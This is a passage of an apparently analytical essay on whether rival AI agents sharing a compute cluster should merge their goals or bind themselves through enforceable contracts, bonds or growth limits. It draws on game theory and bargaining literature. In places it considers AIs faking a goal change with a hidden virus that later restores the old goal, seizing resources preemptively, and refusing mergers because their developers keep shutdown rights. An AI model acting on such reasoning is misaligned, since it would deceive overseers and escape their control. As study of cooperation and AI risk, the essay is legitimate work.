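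If the agents agreed on a policy that didn't maximise any weighted sum of their utilities, they could switch to another that was better for both. They could still settle on an outcome by any method that seemed fair to them and then work out which weights fit it, instead of bargaining over the weights directly.

Both agents have to use the same weights. If both keep running and rewrite their goals, but S and F each put a weight of 0.6 on their own old goal, their new goals will still conflict. Oesterheld, who writes about cooperation between civilizations in distant parts of the universe, argues that everyone has to maximise the same weighted sum to get the full gains from trade.

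With square-root utilities, the outer edge of the graph is curved, and each pair of weights has a single optimal point. With linear utilities, the edge is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and every point on it is optimal under equal weights, so the agents had to draw lots. Critch suggests that the parties could also adjust their utility functions slightly to make the edge curve.

The blogger Scott Alexander described an informal version of the proposal, which LessWrong's wiki quotes in its entry on *values handshakes*. One AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and would win a war with probability 0.6. The other wants thumbtacks. They both rewrite themselves as a new AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Unlike a treaty that gives each AI part of the universe, merging lets them use every resource for whichever product it suits best without trading, and face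 any third party as one. But if each AI's utility rises in direct proportion to the amount of its product, giving their utilities weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would generally produce only paperclips. To get a mix, the AIs would need utilities with diminishing returns.

Dai had noticed a related problem two months after first proposing mergers. In an example from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, another gets 1 if at least 60 percent becomes staples, and each gets 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or by each converting half the universe. An AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. If both AIs knew beforehand which goal that was, the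 AI with the other goal would refuse to merge.

Each AI might accept roughly an even chance of getting the outcome it prefers. But an agent that maximises expected utility values a lottery at the average of its outcomes, so it never prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to the better one. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an agent that is irrational under standard decision theory, and that the standard theory of rationality might be too narrow for agents that represent groups.

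If the two AIs toss the coin themselves before giving the new agent its goal, they don't need to create an irrational agent. Each AI prefers the toss to a war, and the new agent maximises one of the two functions. More generally, they can draw lots between different pairs of weights to reach any point on a straight stretch of the edge.

This doesn't fully remove the worry that a goal that takes fewer resources to satisfy will crowd out one that takes more. Suppose that paperclips and staples have equal weight and linear value. If a staple takes 1 percent more resources to make than a paperclip, the joint agent makes only paperclips. The staple AI can ask for a larger weight if it foresees this, but the resources needed for each may change after the merger.

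Diminishing returns make the effect milder. If an hour on the cluster became twice as productive for S's goal, the joint agent with square-root utilities would raise S's share from 60 to 75 percent, and F's utility would fall from 6.32 to 5. F can still have good reason to accept this risk in advance if the same doubling is just as likely to happen to its own goal instead. F's utility would then average 7.85, compared with 7.63 with a fixed 60/40 split, and S would gain slightly too. An agent under a contract might want to withdraw once it saw which goal had benefited, but after a merger there is no separate agent left to withdraw.

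### When the agents disagree about the future

S and F may have different beliefs as well as different goals. Dai first proposed averaging both, but later gave an example in which this goes wrong. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2. The contents are worth 3 to each. Each AI is 90 percent sure of a different combination. On its own, each would try its guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each guess only a 45 percent chance, value an attempt at 1.35, and leave the safe alone. The AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

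Critch found the general rule that avoids such losses. The joint agent has to judge how well an action serves each party using that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent has since observed. The party that predicts better therefore gains influence over time.

Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90 percent sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot starts with equal weights on their utilities and sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the whole cake. If the robot sees green, Bob gets the whole cake. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this arrangement, compared with 20 from always sharing. Critch proves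 that no fixed weights can give both of them 27.

The joint agent in effect settles a bet, and S and F might well make such a bet about F's growth. Suppose they have the square-root utilities and S starts with the weight of 0.55. S thinks F's next upgrade will work with probability 0.6, and F thinks 0.8. Under Critch's rule, S's share of the cluster falls to 46 percent if the upgrade works and rises to 86 percent if it fails. If the result comes in before the first division, both agents prefer this to a guaranteed 60/40 split. S's expected utility is 7.76 instead of 7.75, and F's is 6.65 instead of 6.32. They could share the gain more evenly by starting S at a slightly higher weight.

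So F's growth can reduce S's share even after a perfect merger. This happens because F predicted the growth better and S agreed to the terms in advance. F can't use its new power to demand anything more. If both agents have the same beliefs about the upgrade, as in the main example, the weights don't change.

A bet gives the loser a reason to walk away. Critch and Russell acknowledge that implicit bets in a contract could help the parties reach agreement, but only if both are still willing to keep the contract after the bets are settled. They also point out that in real life the parties usually continue to exist alongside the machine that acts for them, which their model leaves out. Two companies that own a joint machine would be in this position. S and F would avoid it only if they handed everything over to the joint agent or actually replaced their old goals.

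### Setting the weights and the date

The weights depend on what each agent can expect if the talks fail. Efficiency alone doesn't determine them. Critch notes that a machine that serves only one party is also efficient, since nobody can make the favoured party better off.

If S can act today, F's expected growth helps F very little. S would rather fight now than wait until it is weak, so F must choose between a merger today and a conflict worth 3.6 to F. But if S can't act in time, perhaps because the cluster's owner has temporarily blocked it from taking over machines, F can wait. They might then keep the 60/40 split for one period and fight in the next, which is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 6.3 = 6.07 to F and 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 3.03 to S.

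The following table uses the linear utilities, where the agents draw lots over the joint goal.

| Chance that S can act before F grows | S's payoff if talks fail | F's payoff if talks fail | Chance for S's goal that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.40 | 3.60 | 54 to 64% |
| 50% | 4.22 | 4.84 | 42 to 52% |
| 0% | 3.03 | 6.07 | 30 to 39% |

In the last row, F would lose by agreeing to the 60/40 lottery today. If it also expected to bargain hard next period, it might hold out for even better terms than the table shows. Scott Alexander's suggestion that the AIs share influence according to their chances of victory therefore leaves open whether they should use today's chances, which give S 60 percent, or next period's, which give it 30.

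S should therefore try to merge early. F should try to delay, unless S can punish the delay by acting. A merger protects S only from later power shifts, and even those can affect the weights if both agents already expect them when they merge.

Each agent also has reason to exaggerate its strength, as in Fearon's account of bluffing. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem, because a party that overstates what it could get without a deal may win a larger weight. Unlike an ordinary contract, a merger gives the agents no obvious chance to correct the mistake later.

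If F expects to outgrow S completely, it may never want to merge. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI will normally change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its current one, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the change. An AI that was quickly becoming the most powerful agent would not care how the others treated it. A merger can therefore stop F from reneging later only if F still has something to fear or gain from S when they make the deal.

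The agents might find it easier to merge before they know which of them will grow faster. Suppose they are equally strong and know that one of them, but not which, will soon be able to claim 70 percent of the cluster. With square-root utilities, a merger with equal weights is worth 7.07 to each. If they wait and then split the cluster 70/30, each has an even chance of getting 8.37 or 5.48, which averages only 6.92, so both gain by merging now. Once one of them learns that it will be the stronger, it prefers 8.37 to 7.07 and will no longer agree to equal weights.

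Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers similar deals between major powers and between individuals. It argues that voluntary commitments can improve everyone's prospects by their own standards, but that states would need much stronger ways of enforcing international agreements for a power-sharing deal to hold. The winner would have the same reason to renege as F does.

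Dai suggested in 2008 that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent, as long as each merger brought more gains from cooperation. Agents that can only rewrite themselves might stop when two groups are left, because there would be no trusted third party to check the final rewrite.

Dai added in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that developers who want a safe AI to stay competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. This may conflict with keeping it under human control. If the company that runs S insists on being able to shut S down or change its goals, F has good reason to refuse a merger, because the company could later rewrite the joint agent. S would then have to choose between an ordinary contract with F and acting while it still can.

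## The case that a merger is only another enforced contract

S and F can merge only if each has a way to be sure of what the other will become. Critics of merging point out that the two agents could use the same method to bind themselves to an ordinary contract instead. Each could keep its own machines, and together they could commit to doing whatever a joint agent would do with the cluster.

### Copying the joint agent

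Suppose S and F have designed a joint agent, J, with whatever goal and weights they like. J is a program that takes in everything S and F observe and returns instructions for S's machines and for F's machines. The agents can do the following instead of building J and handing everything over to it.

1. S replaces its own program with a copy of J that carries out only the instructions for S's machines.
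2. F replaces its program with a copy that carries out only the instructions for F's machines.
3. Each copy checks that the other agent is also running J. If it isn't, the copy does whatever its owner would have done without a deal.

As long as the copies share what they observe, they compute the same instructions and allocate every hour on the cluster as J would have.

The copies can even draw lots, which S and F needed to do when their utilities were linear. Each picks a digit from 0 to 9, and they add the two and keep the last digit of the sum. S's goal wins if that digit is from 0 to 5, so it has a 60 percent chance. The draw is fair if at least one agent picks at random and neither sees the other's digit before choosing.

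The argument also works in reverse, because S and F can take any contract that would bind them both and write it into J's program. Whether they sign a contract or merge, each agent's alternative is the same fight, which is why a permanent split and a lottery over the joint goal had the same range of acceptable terms.

### Programs that read each other

The third step of the construction relies on agents that can read each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows what such agents can achieve. In one example, two programmers each decide whether to let others use their disk space. If S and F took their place, the payoffs might be as follows, with S's payoff first.

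| | F shares | F refuses |
|---|---|---|
| S shares | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| S refuses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gains 1 by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose each agent submits a program that can read the other's before acting, and both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to mine, share; otherwise refuse." Both share and get 2. If F submits anything else, S's program refuses, and F gets at most 1. Neither agent can gain by switching to another program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee and Howard found this approach in the 1980s.

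Tennenholtz also proved that programs that read each other can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Each program lists every player's part in the deal and a punishment for any player who submits a different program. On the cluster, an agent will accept no less than its lock-in payoff.

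Requiring programs to match exactly is fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program makes the other defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a sturdier program, a version of FairBot. It cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate too, so no opponent can exploit it. Two copies cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

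Reading the code doesn't always make the outcome obvious. An agent that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds more generous, but two such agents defect against each other if they search long enough for a proof.

Real agents will often know only part of each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's exact code. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, agents that could learn more about each other could sustain more cooperation. Researchers have also tested language models in such games, for instance in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

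### Binding agents that don't exist yet

In Tennenholtz's game, each player submits one program and the game ends once the programs have run. But F keeps rewriting itself as it grows. If it can submit a new program next period, its best credible offer today is still 4.33, and S still prefers to act. Reading each other's code therefore solves the prisoner's dilemma but not the problem that growth creates. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists an agent's ability to modify code after inspection as one weakness of this kind of commitment.

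The contract therefore needs a clause that lets F build, or turn itself into, only agents that keep the terms and obey this same clause. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a US guarantee not to use certain AI systems to trample other countries, with a similar clause that would let those systems help develop new AI only in ways that preserved the guarantee. But developers already find it hard to steer one system reliably, and steering many generations would presumably be harder. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a system may revise the process by which it improves itself. The new process might accept changes that the old one ruled out, so someone has to check the guarantees again.

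Critics of merging can reply that J will rewrite itself too. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that trusting a successor and trusting another AI are the same problem, because in both cases an agent has to rely on something it can't fully understand. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats an agent's future self as another part of its environment. If this is right, a method that could keep J's successors loyal to the agreed weights could also keep F's successors loyal to the contract.

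### Is a new agent easier to check?

Dai preferred merging partly because checking a new AI as it is built seemed much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. F could show S one program while running another, but cheating would be harder if S watched F's replacement being built from the start.

This advantage comes from building something new, which the agents can do without merging. They could build two new agents under the same supervision, write the contract into both, and then shut themselves down as they would in a merger. Merging would still save some work, because only one program would need checking, and two separate agents would have to keep confirming that they were dealing with each other and not an impostor.

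A contract may even need less checking than a merger. Under the scheme Ciliberto and colleagues propose, neither party has to inspect or trust the other's agent, because the agent must supply a proof before each operation can run. S could rely on these proofs without knowing anything about F's goals, whereas to rely on J it has to know J's goal exactly. But the proofs protect S only on the system that requires them, and only in cases the system's model covers, so F may have other ways to harm S.

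### Gaps in contracts and goals

Nobody can list in advance everything that might happen to a shared cluster. Suppose the contract gives S 60 percent of the hours, and the owner then adds a second cluster that the contract doesn't mention. F could take all of it without breaking the contract. J, with the square-root utilities, would divide the extra output 60/40 without new negotiations, because its utility function also ranks outcomes that S and F never considered.

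*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that goals are so complete. It compares an AI's objective to an incomplete contract, because developers can't specify what they want in every situation. When people contract with each other, law and culture supply terms they left out, but an AI doesn't automatically have access to these.

J could have the same problem. Suppose S and F define J's utility function in terms of hours, and the owner then installs chips that do ten times as much work per hour. J might give S its 60 percent of the hours entirely on the old chips and rate this as a perfect division.

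The agents could also close the gaps in their contract by adding one sentence: "In any case not covered above, do what J would have done." The contract would then cover every case the goal covers. But someone would have to work out what J would have done, and F, unlike J, would have reason to favour whichever answer gave F more hours.

### An agent that wants to get out

The difference in motive is harder for the critics to explain away. Under a permanent 60/40 contract, F still wants the whole cluster, and with the linear utilities its share is worth 4. Once F has a 0.7 chance of winning a fight, a way out of the contract is worth 6.3 − 4 = 2.3 to it, rising to 5 if F becomes certain to win. So as F gets better at finding loopholes, it also has more to gain from finding one.

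Accidents also affect the two arrangements differently. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of mistakenly deleting the code that contains the contract or the shared goal. That code then has a 74 percent chance of surviving 30 rewrites. J has reason to look for such mistakes and repair them before they affect its goal, while F has reason to leave them alone, or to keep trying rewrites until one removes the contract.

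*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent can safely have the power to rewrite itself, provided that it anticipates the effects of the rewrite and judges the future by its current utility function. J would meet these conditions if S and F built it well, but the proof assumes an agent that always makes the best choice. According to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), an agent that chooses imperfectly can drift away from its original goal exponentially fast as it rewrites itself. So a merger can fail even if it leaves nobody with a motive to escape.

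F could also fake the merger. Miller and colleagues note that an agent's old goal is best served if others wrongly believe the agent has changed. The agent could also really adopt the shared goal, but first hide a virus in its code that will later restore the old goal. Once it has changed, it no longer wants the virus to work. The AI in their story spends a lot of computing power searching itself for such a virus, because its past self might have planted one and then altered its memories. F would therefore help S find the virus in a merger, whereas under a contract S or its enforcer would have to outwit F.

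Critics can answer that F in the original construction replaced its whole program with a copy of J. No part of that copy aims to get the cluster for F, so it has no more motive to escape than J would. F keeps a motive to escape only if its old goal still guides its planning and the contract merely blocks some of the plans. This answer is correct, but it concedes most of their objection. An agent that decides everything as J would has in effect adopted J's goal, so the contract the critics describe amounts to a merger.

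An agent that gives up its old goal may later accept one that opposes it. In another of Miller and colleagues' stories, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both switch to valuing the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips after willingly changing its goal twice.

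Under a contract, the agent would still have judged the second offer by its own goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have accepted the shared goal only if it also committed permanently to refusing any further change that was worse by its original goal. That safeguard is much like a contract term inside a merged goal.

### Keeping agreements by disposition

An agent might also keep agreements without an enforcer or any concern for the other party. The philosopher David Gauthier described a "constrained maximiser", which pursues its own interests but cooperates with agents it expects to cooperate in return, as long as it ends up better off than if nobody cooperated.

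The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the difference between ordinary and constrained maximisers with an example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each would most like to have both. Ordinary maximisers would never swap, because each would keep their own cap whatever the other did, but two constrained maximisers who recognised each other as such would swap.

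Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, adds a delay, which brings it closer to F's situation. A traveller is stranded in the desert without money. A driver who is very good at reading people offers a lift in return for 100 dollars on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. The driver can foresee this and takes only travellers who would pay anyway.

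Updateless decision theory generalises this lesson. An ordinary maximiser picks the best action given everything it now knows, while an updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to have from the start, before it learned how things turned out. For F, a policy of keeping the 60/40 contract is worth 4, provided S can recognise that policy and signs. A policy of breaking the contract later is worth 3.6, because S foresees the breach and acts first. So an updateless F keeps the contract even after growing stronger, when its share is worth 4 and it could get 6.3 by fighting for the whole cluster.

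F might not keep this disposition. An ordinary maximiser that adopted it just to get S's signature would gain 0.4 today, then 2.3 next period by dropping it. A fully updateless F wouldn't drop it, because "drop the disposition after growing" is one of the policies it has already rejected. But developers may change how F decides. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) notes that AI systems can be copied, modified and retired, and that which variants spread depends on their performance. A version of F that gives up 60 percent of the hours may spread less than one that doesn't.

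S also has to be able to tell whether F will keep the contract or break it. Suppose S always recognises a keeper but sometimes fails to spot a breaker. A breaker gets 3.6 if S spots it and at least 0.4 + 0.9 × 6.3 = 6.07 if S misses it. Since a keeper gets 4, F does better as a keeper only if S spots at least 84 percent of breakers. If S expects a breaker to fight next period, S should sign only when it is about 80 percent sure that F is a keeper.

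Even proof that F follows updateless decision theory wouldn't show that F will keep the contract. If S can't tell agents that keep contracts from agents that break them, or couldn't act today even if it could, F gains nothing from a policy of keeping the contract, and an updateless F will break it. S needs evidence about what F will do with this particular contract.

Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals their utility functions and nothing else. They expect reputation to help less, because an AI that cheats can later win back trust by visibly rewriting itself to be honest. They add that once such rewriting is possible, an AI that declines to do it looks suspicious.

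An AI that can rewrite its utility function to make its promises credible can also make its demands credible. In Miller and colleagues' example, two agents have to agree on how to divide 100 dollars or get nothing. An agent that has rewritten itself to lose an enormous amount of utility if it gets less than 80 dollars will probably get 80. If both agents have done this, they get nothing. S and F could lose a good deal on the cluster in the same way if S made itself unable to accept less than 64 percent and F made itself unable to accept less than 46 percent.

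### What the stronger agent wants

Contracts can work between agents that don't care about each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of roommates who agree that anyone who fails to clean up must pay for the next cleaning service. They don't have to care about each other's comfort, because the bill makes cleaning up worthwhile. But a roommate who becomes rich enough may prefer to pay the bill and leave the mess. Likewise, to hold F to the 60/40 split, the penalty would have to be more than 2.3 after F's first jump in power, and more than 5 once F was certain to win.

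A merger changes what F wants, whereas a contract changes only what F may do or what it gets for doing it. With perfect and permanent enforcement, this difference doesn't affect how the agents divide the cluster. It matters when enforcement might fail, because F will take S's hours at the first opportunity if it still wants them, but not if it has adopted the shared goal.

Either way, S needs to settle the terms early. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that a commitment device is most likely to work if the weaker side secures it while still holding leverage, because the two sides have to bargain over the terms. After that, S's safety depends on the enforcer keeping up with F if they signed a contract, or on whether F's goal really changed and stays changed through every later rewrite if they merged.

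## The case that contracts can be made to survive unequal growth

The cluster contract fails by a fairly small margin. The most F can credibly promise S is worth 4.33, but S can get 5.4 by acting today. Saving the contract without changing either agent's goals requires giving S another 1.07 that it can count on.

### Bonds

F could give a third party an asset that it loses if it reneges, even if it wins the fight. A bond worth K lowers what F can gain by force next period from 6.3 to 6.3 − K. S can then believe a larger promise, and it signs if

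1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.3 + K) ≥ 5.4.

A bond of about 1.19 is enough. F has good reason to post it, because it keeps the bond and can end up with 4.6 from the deal instead of the 3.6 it expects from a fight. S would get the whole cluster for one period and about 49 percent of it from then on, so this bond doesn't restore the 60/40 split. Holding F to 60/40 would take a bond of 2.3. Both bond sizes rise quickly with F's strength.

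| F's chance of winning next period | Smallest bond that saves some deal | Bond that saves the 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.19 | 2.30 |
| 0.8 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| 1.0 | 3.89 | 5.00 |

An asset that F can never use again makes a poor bond. By locking it away, F would lose the full 1.19, more than the 1 it gains from the deal, and would then have nothing left to lose by reneging. *Demonstrating Restraint*, which looks at how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI, suggests housing computer chips in another country. The US could keep using them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the US broke the agreement. F could similarly run part of its work on machines that someone else controls.

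F may renege once a bond expires, but in the cluster example, delaying that can be enough to keep S from fighting. Suppose F posts a bond of 1.2 and gets it back after the third period, and S has the whole cluster until then. From the fourth period on, F takes 63 percent. The contract is worth 5.41 to S, slightly more than fighting.

It's harder to say who could hold the bond against a much stronger F. If F had an even chance of taking back the bond while seizing the cluster, the bond would have to be twice as large. With a 90 percent chance, it would have to be worth 11.9, more than the cluster. *Demonstrating Restraint* offers a partial answer, which is that the holder only needs to destroy the asset as soon as it notices the breach, not defend it. The attacker therefore has to surprise two targets at once. An automatic trigger would react faster than a person, but the larger the bond,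 the more F would worry that S could set the trigger off with faked evidence.

A holder that can react so quickly may also be able to cut off F's access to the cluster, in which case it could enforce the contract without a bond. The bond is most useful when the third party can reach F's assets but can't protect S.

Growth can also erode the bond's value, since a sum that matters to F today may be trivial once F runs a much larger operation. The bond could increase over time, or consist of something that doesn't become more plentiful as AI improves. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a country could use historical artefacts. For F, a fixed share of its own future computing time might work.

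Mutual shareholding works in a similar way. If F owned part of S's future output, F would damage its own property by shutting S out, unless it could just take that output.

### Limiting the growth

In Powell's model, the parties bargain over benefits while their power changes on its own. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why a rising state wouldn't offer to give up some of its future power instead. In his model, two states bargain over two rounds, and each offer divides both a territory and a stock of military resources. The division of resources in the first round fixes each side's chance of winning a war in the second. Chadefaux proved that the states never fight in equilibrium, however large or fast the power shift would otherwise have been.

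F could therefore save a deal by limiting its chance of winning next period to about 0.568 instead of 0.7. A contract with fixed shares requires a tighter limit. If S accepts 54 percent, the least it would take today, F's share is worth 4.6, and F will keep to the contract as long as its chance of winning stays below 0.511. The original 60/40 split survives only if that chance is no higher than 0.444, so F would have to give up most of its expected growth in power.

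States have made such concessions. At the Washington naval conference of 1922, the United States agreed to destroy ships to end its naval race with Britain and Japan, even though it was on its way to having the strongest fleet in the world. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by a treaty in 1951, let the German economy grow but put coal and steel under a joint authority, so that France would get an early warning of rearmament. Chadefaux suspects that many more cases leave no trace, because a state that expects trouble may decide not to build up its forces.

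A laboratory experiment also offers some support. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had volunteers play a two-stage bargaining game. The declining side could accept an offer or fight, and the odds shifted towards the rising side between the stages. The players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller.

F can't give up skill the way a state can scrap ships. Chadefaux notes the same problem with morale, training and knowledge, but argues that these matter mostly in combination with material resources. A state whose officers improve can offset the gain by giving up some ships. Likewise, as F gets smarter, it might give up permissions on the cluster to keep its chance of winning a fight about the same.

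Permissions can only be given up in discrete chunks, however, and Chadefaux shows that this can make the remedy fail. Suppose F can keep an administrator right and reach 0.7, or give it up and fall to 0.1. If F gives it up, S will be able to lock in 8.1 next period, and the most S can credibly promise F today is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 8.1) = 2.71. F can get 3.6 by fighting now, so the concession removes S's reason to fight but gives F one.

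F may also want to grow for reasons unrelated to S. The deal is worth at most 1 more to F than a fight, so F will refuse the limit if it would lose more than that in other work. Chadefaux makes this point about China, which might not be willing to slow its economy to reassure its neighbours. Unequal patience is also a problem. When economic growth is the source of power, the rising state has to make large concessions early and collect its reward later, which an impatient state won't do. An F that expects its developers to replace it within months could easily be impatient.

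F could share its improvements with S instead of growing more slowly. Both agents would become more productive, and their relative power would change less. But F has reason to keep its best improvements to itself, and S may not be able to tell whether code from F contains a back door.

All of this works better if F gives something up now than if it promises to hold back later. The United States couldn't quickly rebuild a fleet it had scrapped, but F's developers can release a better model next month. Chadefaux's proof also covers only two rounds. If the improvements keep coming, F has to make a new concession each time.

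### Growth that F chooses

In the running example, F grows whatever S does, which may be unrealistic. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises work with Alexandre Debs in which they argue that most large, fast power shifts come from deliberate military investment, not economic growth. If the other side can see the investment perfectly, peace always prevails, because the potential investor knows that investing would provoke an attack and so doesn't invest.

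The same reasoning could protect the 60/40 contract without a bond or a written limit. Suppose F has to start an upgrade one period before it takes effect, and S can see it start. S would then act at once, because the 5.4 it would get by acting is more than anything F could promise. F would get 3.6 instead of the 4 it has under the contract, so it would not start the upgrade.

The outcome then depends on whether S can see what F is doing. If F can upgrade in secret, S should sign only if it is at least about 80 percent sure that F won't, the same threshold as for an F that might break its word. Otherwise it should fight today. If the chance of a secret upgrade is 25 percent, that fight would be unnecessary three times out of four. An honest F therefore gains a lot by letting S inspect it, but the inspection has to cover work at F's company as well as F's own code, because F may not know what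 its developers are planning.

F's developers, rather than F, may decide whether to upgrade it. They might do so to win customers and never think about the cluster. The threat of a fight deters them only if they know about it and care what happens in the cluster.

### Terms that follow power

The contract could let F's share rise with F's power instead of holding that power down. Economists have studied this idea in limited-commitment contracts, which each party can leave whenever it likes. Narayana Kocherlakota (1996) and Ethan Ligon, Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall (2002) used them to explain how people insure each other informally, for example when villagers help neighbours after a bad harvest even though no court makes them. The best contract of this kind keeps the parties' weights fixed until one party would do better by leaving, then raises that party's weight just enough to make it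 stay.

With the square-root utilities, this works well on the cluster. Once F has grown, a 44 percent share is enough to match the utility of 6.64 it can expect from a fight. S still has 56 percent, and its weight has fallen only from 0.55 to 0.53. If F later loses its lead, its share stays at 44 percent until S could do better by leaving.

A merger would have kept the weight at 0.55 throughout. The difference is small here but grows with F's power. If F became certain to win a fight, the contract would have to give it 90 percent of the cluster, and S's weight would fall to 0.25. S would foresee a sudden jump of that size and fight before it happened.

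F stops at 44 percent only if it believes that asking for more would end the cooperation, but a weakened S would accept much less to avoid a fight. In the village models, if someone breaks the arrangement, everyone goes back to looking after themselves. This punishment is easier to believe than a threat by S to start a fight it would probably lose.

With the original linear utilities, adjusting the terms can't save the contract, because the 4.33 that F can promise already allows for F's share to rise. The adjustment gives F a reason to stay in the contract but takes away what S needed in order to sign.

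Making the shares depend on F's growth does help if that growth is uncertain. Suppose F's chance of winning will either jump to 0.7 next period or stay at 0.4 for good. The contract can give S the whole cluster now, then 37 percent of it if the jump happens and 64 percent if it doesn't. S prefers this to fighting as long as it thinks the probability of a jump is below about 56 percent. Under a rigid 60/40 contract that F would break after a jump, that threshold falls to 20 percent, the same as for a secret upgrade.

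### Signals of restraint

F might try to convince S that it won't use its power even when it could. The easiest way is to say so, but S has little reason to believe it. F could instead give up something valuable, on the theory that only an agent with good intentions would do so.

In this case the incentives are the reverse of what the theory assumes. If S signs the 60/40 contract, an F that means to keep it gains only 0.4, while an F that means to break it gains about 2.47. The dishonest F would therefore sacrifice up to six times as much to look honest. *Demonstrating Restraint* reaches the same conclusion about countries that might use AI to dominate others. It argues that sacrifices a country makes regardless of what it does later can't separate the restrained from the aggressive, because both want to avoid a preventive attack and the aggressive one has more to gain. The signal has to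 make a party lose more if it breaks its word. A bond does this, and so does a public promise if breaking it would ruin F's reputation, although an F that could dominate everyone might stop caring what they thought of it.

Intentions can also change. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the type shift problem and notes that a country's leaders may be replaced or may want different things once they have overwhelming power. An AI agent's developers can replace it much more often than voters replace a government.

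F could offer to restrict itself instead of giving S evidence about its character. The paper describes weapons that fire only after an attack, but finds simpler limits more promising, such as a missile that disables itself over another country's territory. The missile only has to detect its location, while a weapon of the first kind has to detect correctly whether an attack has happened, even though both sides might try to fool it. Similarly, F could accept tools that work only on its own part of the cluster. S would still have to make sure that F had no other tools.

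According to the paper, signals are more promising when S is unsure what will happen. For example, if S is 70 percent confident that F will keep the contract and needs to be about 80 percent confident to sign, even a fairly weak signal could be enough.

### Law instead of shared goals

So far S and F have been almost alone. In a larger society, F would have contracts with many other agents and would need courts, banks and customers to keep trusting it. If breaking its contract with S would cost F more than 2.3 in lost business elsewhere, F would keep the 60/40 split. This potential loss would work like a bond, and it could grow as F grew.

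The economist Robin Hanson made the general case in 2009 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that someone who had to move to another country would look for useful work, cheap goods and protection from theft, and wouldn't check surveys of its people's values. Humans, he argued, should judge future robots similarly. While robots are only somewhat more capable than people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees with savings but few skills to sell, and will depend on robots respecting their property. Hanson thought this respect for property could last if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a follow-up on the blog, adds that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to live with strangers who think differently, and that the strangers only have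 to be similar enough to use these methods.

If Hanson is right, S needs F to depend on a legal system that also protects S, but doesn't need F to share its goals. A reader commented on the 2009 post that such a system must include effective ways to stop anyone from gaining central power. That is the main difficulty, because law can't bind an F that has become more powerful than everyone who enforces it. The system also has to stay useful to the most capable AIs. If they could merge, as Dai suggested, they might no longer need laws among themselves, and the agents they left out would lose the protection those laws had given them.

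AIs may also have reason to protect weaker owners because they will become weak themselves. Newer models will overtake F, so it might not want to help establish the practice of taking property from whoever has fallen behind. Suppose F would be safe if it kept its contract with S, but seizing the cluster would create some chance each period that a stronger successor took everything from it. A chance of only about 6.4 percent per period would be enough for F to prefer keeping its 40 percent share.

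This argument depends mainly on the assumption that good behaviour will keep F safe, but a successor may take F's property however F treated S. If one AI expects never to be overtaken, it doesn't have this reason for restraint. The AI just before it can foresee this, so it gains nothing from restraint either, and the same reasoning can then be repeated for each earlier AI, back to F. The argument also fails if F's successors share F's goals, because F would then have little to fear from them.

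### Gains from trade

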